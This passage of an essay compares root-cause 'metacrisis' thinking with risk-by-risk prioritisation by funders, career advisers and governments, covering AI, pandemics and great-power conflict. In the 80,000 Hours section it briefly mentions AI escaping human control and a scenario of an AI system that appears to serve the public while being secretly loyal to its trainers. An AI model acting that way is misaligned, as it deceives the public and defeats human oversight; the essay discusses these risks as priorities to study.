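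Diego first replies that AGI may take much longer than Amina expects, and that some people should prepare for that. This is reasonable, but his programme isn't the only one that would be useful in that case. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if AGI is a long way off. One of its teams plans specifically for AGI within a few years, while the others divide the work by topic and hedge across different arrival dates.

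Diego's second reply is that culture already changes fast, citing internet slang that Amina has never heard of. Slang is a poor guide to how quickly people change their minds about rivalry or technology. Public alarm about fallout from the 1954 hydrogen bomb test took nine years to produce a partial ban on testing, even though the campaigners knew exactly what they wanted. Diego admits that his movement is still trying to define its problem. One sympathetic reader of the dialogue wished that people had started these conversations ten or twenty years earlier.

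Diego also argues that AI could speed up cultural change. It probably will, though the change could as easily be towards propaganda as towards wisdom. A more promising, practical version of his idea is AI tools that improve important decisions, which 80,000 Hours includes among its newer priorities. A system that helped two governments find terms they could both verify might be useful within a year or two, and it would not have to change anybody's values.

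### AI as a risk and as a driver of other risks

AI complicates the dispute because it may be both the largest single risk and a cause of several others. In a 2025 paper, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Humanity would then face, in quick succession, new weapons of mass destruction, governments that use AI to hold power permanently, and decisions about the moral status of digital beings.

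If they are right, Diego's worry that new dangers will keep replacing old ones is better founded than his historical examples suggest. But his remedy looks even slower by comparison, because the dangers would arrive within years. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) compares people today to hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago, who could not have pictured a city of millions. The comparison supports general preparation, much like Beckstead's argument about the telephone, although today's funders can already see some of the dangers developing.

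"AI" is still too broad for a grant to target. Suppose there is a 10% risk that humanity loses control of AI and a 3% risk from an engineered pandemic, and that a third of the pandemic risk exists because AI would help an attacker design the virus.

| Remedy | Risk it could reduce |
|---|---|
| Research that makes AI systems follow their developers' intentions | 10 points |
| Slowing the development of all advanced AI | 11 points |
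| Safeguards that stop AI models from helping to make viruses | 1 point |
| Screening orders for dangerous DNA | 3 points |

Counting AI as a driver adds only one point to its importance here, so it barely affects the choice between AI and pandemics. The driver role matters more to a biosecurity specialist, who might otherwise overlook the safeguards on AI models. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals reflects this thinking by warning that AI could make novel biological weapons easier to produce.

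The table would look different if AI caused most of every other risk. Slowing AI would then be the upstream remedy that root-cause writers are looking for, at least for this century. But those writers would disagree about whether AI was the root, because rivalry, profit and curiosity all push people to develop it.

*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* starts from the same premise but argues that effective altruists should expand beyond traditional AI safety to problems such as AI's effect on public knowledge, the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Believing in one great driver of risk can therefore lead people to work on more problems.

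### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its cause areas in 2025. It usually moves money between areas until an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in each, a method Berger calls "marginalist". A grant to address a root cause shared by several risks can get funded this way, but someone has to propose it and make a convincing case for what it would achieve.

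That condition is hard for upstream work to meet. In 2022 the organisation looked into preventing civil wars. It was fairly convinced the problem was important and neglected, but very unsure whether small projects, such as therapy for former fighters, could affect something as large as a war. The organisation has large programmes for AI and biosecurity but appears to have no comparable programme for rivalry between states.

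Its biosecurity plan shows how general direct work can be. The plan has four parts: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist the spread of disease, detection systems that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, and rapid development of treatments and vaccines. All four could work against a virus nobody has designed yet. The plan therefore addresses part of Diego's complaint about whack-a-mole without needing a theory of why someone might release a virus.

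Berger also describes a weakness of the marginalist method that should interest root-cause writers. The method can't rank organisations that don't exist yet, and some of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until its staff found a founder. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first class had five fellows. MATS now runs several classes a year of about 100 fellows each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

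Metacrisis advocates can fairly argue that their field, too, has few good projects to fund because so few people have paid to start any. But MATS could count how many of its graduates found work on a defined problem. A funder giving root-cause work the same chance would need an early sign of success that is as easy to check, and Diego doesn't suggest one.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its list

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice rather than grants, changed its ranking more openly than most funders change their budgets. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its reasons were that the risks are significant, that fairly little work has gone into reducing them, and that AGI might arrive within a decade.

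Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced three changes that show how much a ranking depends on its categories.

80,000 Hours removed "meta" problems, including improving institutional decision-making, from its list. It still considers this work very important, but had always found such problems hard to rank against the specific problems they are supposed to help solve. Improving institutional decisions was about as close as the list came to a root-cause remedy. Amina raises the same difficulty with the metacrisis, and Diego partly concedes, suggesting it might be more useful as a way of thinking than as a problem to put on a list.

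It also made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict, because nuclear war accounts for much of the danger of such a conflict. This makes sense for a war between the United States and Russia. But a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could also be a global catastrophe, and Pakistan isn't on Clare's list of great powers, so a reader who thinks only about great powers could miss that risk.

The third change was a new entry, near the top, for the use of AI to seize power. An older article about "stable totalitarianism" had covered a similar topic, but 80,000 Hours wrote the new one around specific scenarios, such as an AI system that appears to serve the public but is secretly loyal to whoever trained it. 80,000 Hours thinks this work might be even more important for people to consider than work on the risk of AI taking over, partly because so few people do it. The narrower framing raised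 the problem's rank, which is consistent with the method's tendency to favour narrow problems.

The list now starts with AI that escapes human control, followed by AI-enabled power grabs and catastrophic pandemics. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), a reprint from January, states that AI and pandemics have been top issues since 2016, so the new strategy changed the emphasis more than the first choice. 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, and it warns that its views on them will go out of date. Its staff might be slow to notice a promising new way to prevent war if it had nothing to do with AI.

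80,000 Hours also gives a reason to spend a little on ideas like Diego's. When several people share a goal, one of them can explore an unfamiliar problem, and the rest can follow if it looks promising. That argument supports a small grant but not a permanent programme that never reports a result. The grant would need a clear question to answer, such as whether any measurable belief predicts how willing officials are to cooperate with a rival.

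### Organisations devoted to the metacrisis

Diego names three organisations in the movement: Life Itself, Perspectiva and the Civilization Research Institute, which Schmachtenberger helped to found. They mainly write, teach and bring people together, and Diego describes the movement as doing more to clarify problems than to solve them. This follows from their view that people don't yet understand the root cause, so funding should go first to understanding it, while work such as improving respirators treats only a symptom.

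Efforts to clarify the metacrisis risk never ending, because writers have no agreed way to tell when the public has understood it. A biosecurity team, by contrast, knows when it has tested a respirator. These groups might still find something that specialists have missed, and their budgets are so small that the world would lose little if they failed. One reader of the dialogue pointed out another drawback of their framing. Describing nuclear war, climate change and AI as symptoms of one disease suggests that they are about equally dangerous, and the break-even point between upstream and direct work depends heavily on whether they are.

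### What governments do

The British government assesses acute and chronic risks separately. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as a pandemic, a cyber-attack or the failure of the power grid. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case and judge how likely and how harmful it would be. Its Chronic Risks Analysis, published in 2025, covers 26 slower problems, such as climate change, resistance to antibiotics and the effects of AI. Chronic risks can make acute ones more likely or harder to handle. Research on polycrises describes a similar relationship between stresses and triggers.

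Keeping separate lists of sudden events and slow problems lets officials discuss shared pressures without claiming that one of them is the root cause. But a slow problem has no single worst day to plan for, so officials find it harder to say which department should act and what it should buy. A list of sudden events leads more naturally to stockpiles, exercises and emergency plans.

Even a high rank on the register didn't guarantee good preparation. British officials had treated pandemic influenza as one of the country's gravest risks for more than a decade before Covid-19, but the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied on one scenario, in which a new flu would spread whatever the government did, and had thought too little about how to stop a different virus from spreading. The inquiry recommended considering a wider range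 of scenarios. Risk-by-risk analysis had failed, but the remedy was better analysis of pandemics. A theory of modern culture would not have helped planners choose between a flu vaccine and a contact-tracing system.

In RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government, Willis and colleagues examined six hazards one at a time, but they also identified influences that several of the hazards share, including the pace of technological change and the weakness of global governance. They recommended more international cooperation as well as research on particular hazards. Risk-by-risk analysis can therefore include common causes. Willis and colleagues treated these causes as factors in their estimates and left open whether they deserve most of the money.

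The law behind the assessment names specific hazards, which affects what the government considers. RAND's six threats don't include a permanent worldwide dictatorship, though it would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. But the same law calls for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Food, water and communications would be useful after almost any of the six threats, so the strategy is general even though Congress didn't ask anyone to identify a common cause.

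### Why the budgets can't be compared

Nobody can judge these framings by what the organisations achieve, because the organisations differ in too many other ways. Coefficient Giving has more than a billion dollars a year to spend, and the metacrisis groups have very little. A government has to plan for floods whether or not that is the best use of the next pound. If Coefficient Giving achieves more, the reason could be its money, its staff or the skill of the people it funds, rather than its framing.

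Budgets also change for several reasons at once. Coefficient Giving attributes its rapid growth in AI grants partly to shorter timelines and partly to a wave of new donors it expects, because organisations need time to hire before they can use the extra money well. Neither reason has much to do with whether the risks share a cause. Coefficient Giving also says its main constraint is a shortage of staff, so some good upstream projects may have gone unfunded because no one had time to look for them.

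Organisations also choose framings that suit what they already do well. 80,000 Hours says it puts more effort into problems where it can give the best advice, so its attention doesn't exactly match its ranking. A group of philosophers is likely to trace the danger to a philosophical root, while engineers will probably favour a technical solution. Budgets would therefore match framings even if the framings had no effect on them.

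Better records could separate the effect of a framing from these other influences. Before making a grant for backchannel talks, a funder could write down the grant it would make if it considered each risk alone, along with its estimates for both grants. 80,000 Hours could count how many of the people it advises went into institutional reform before and after it took that problem off the list.
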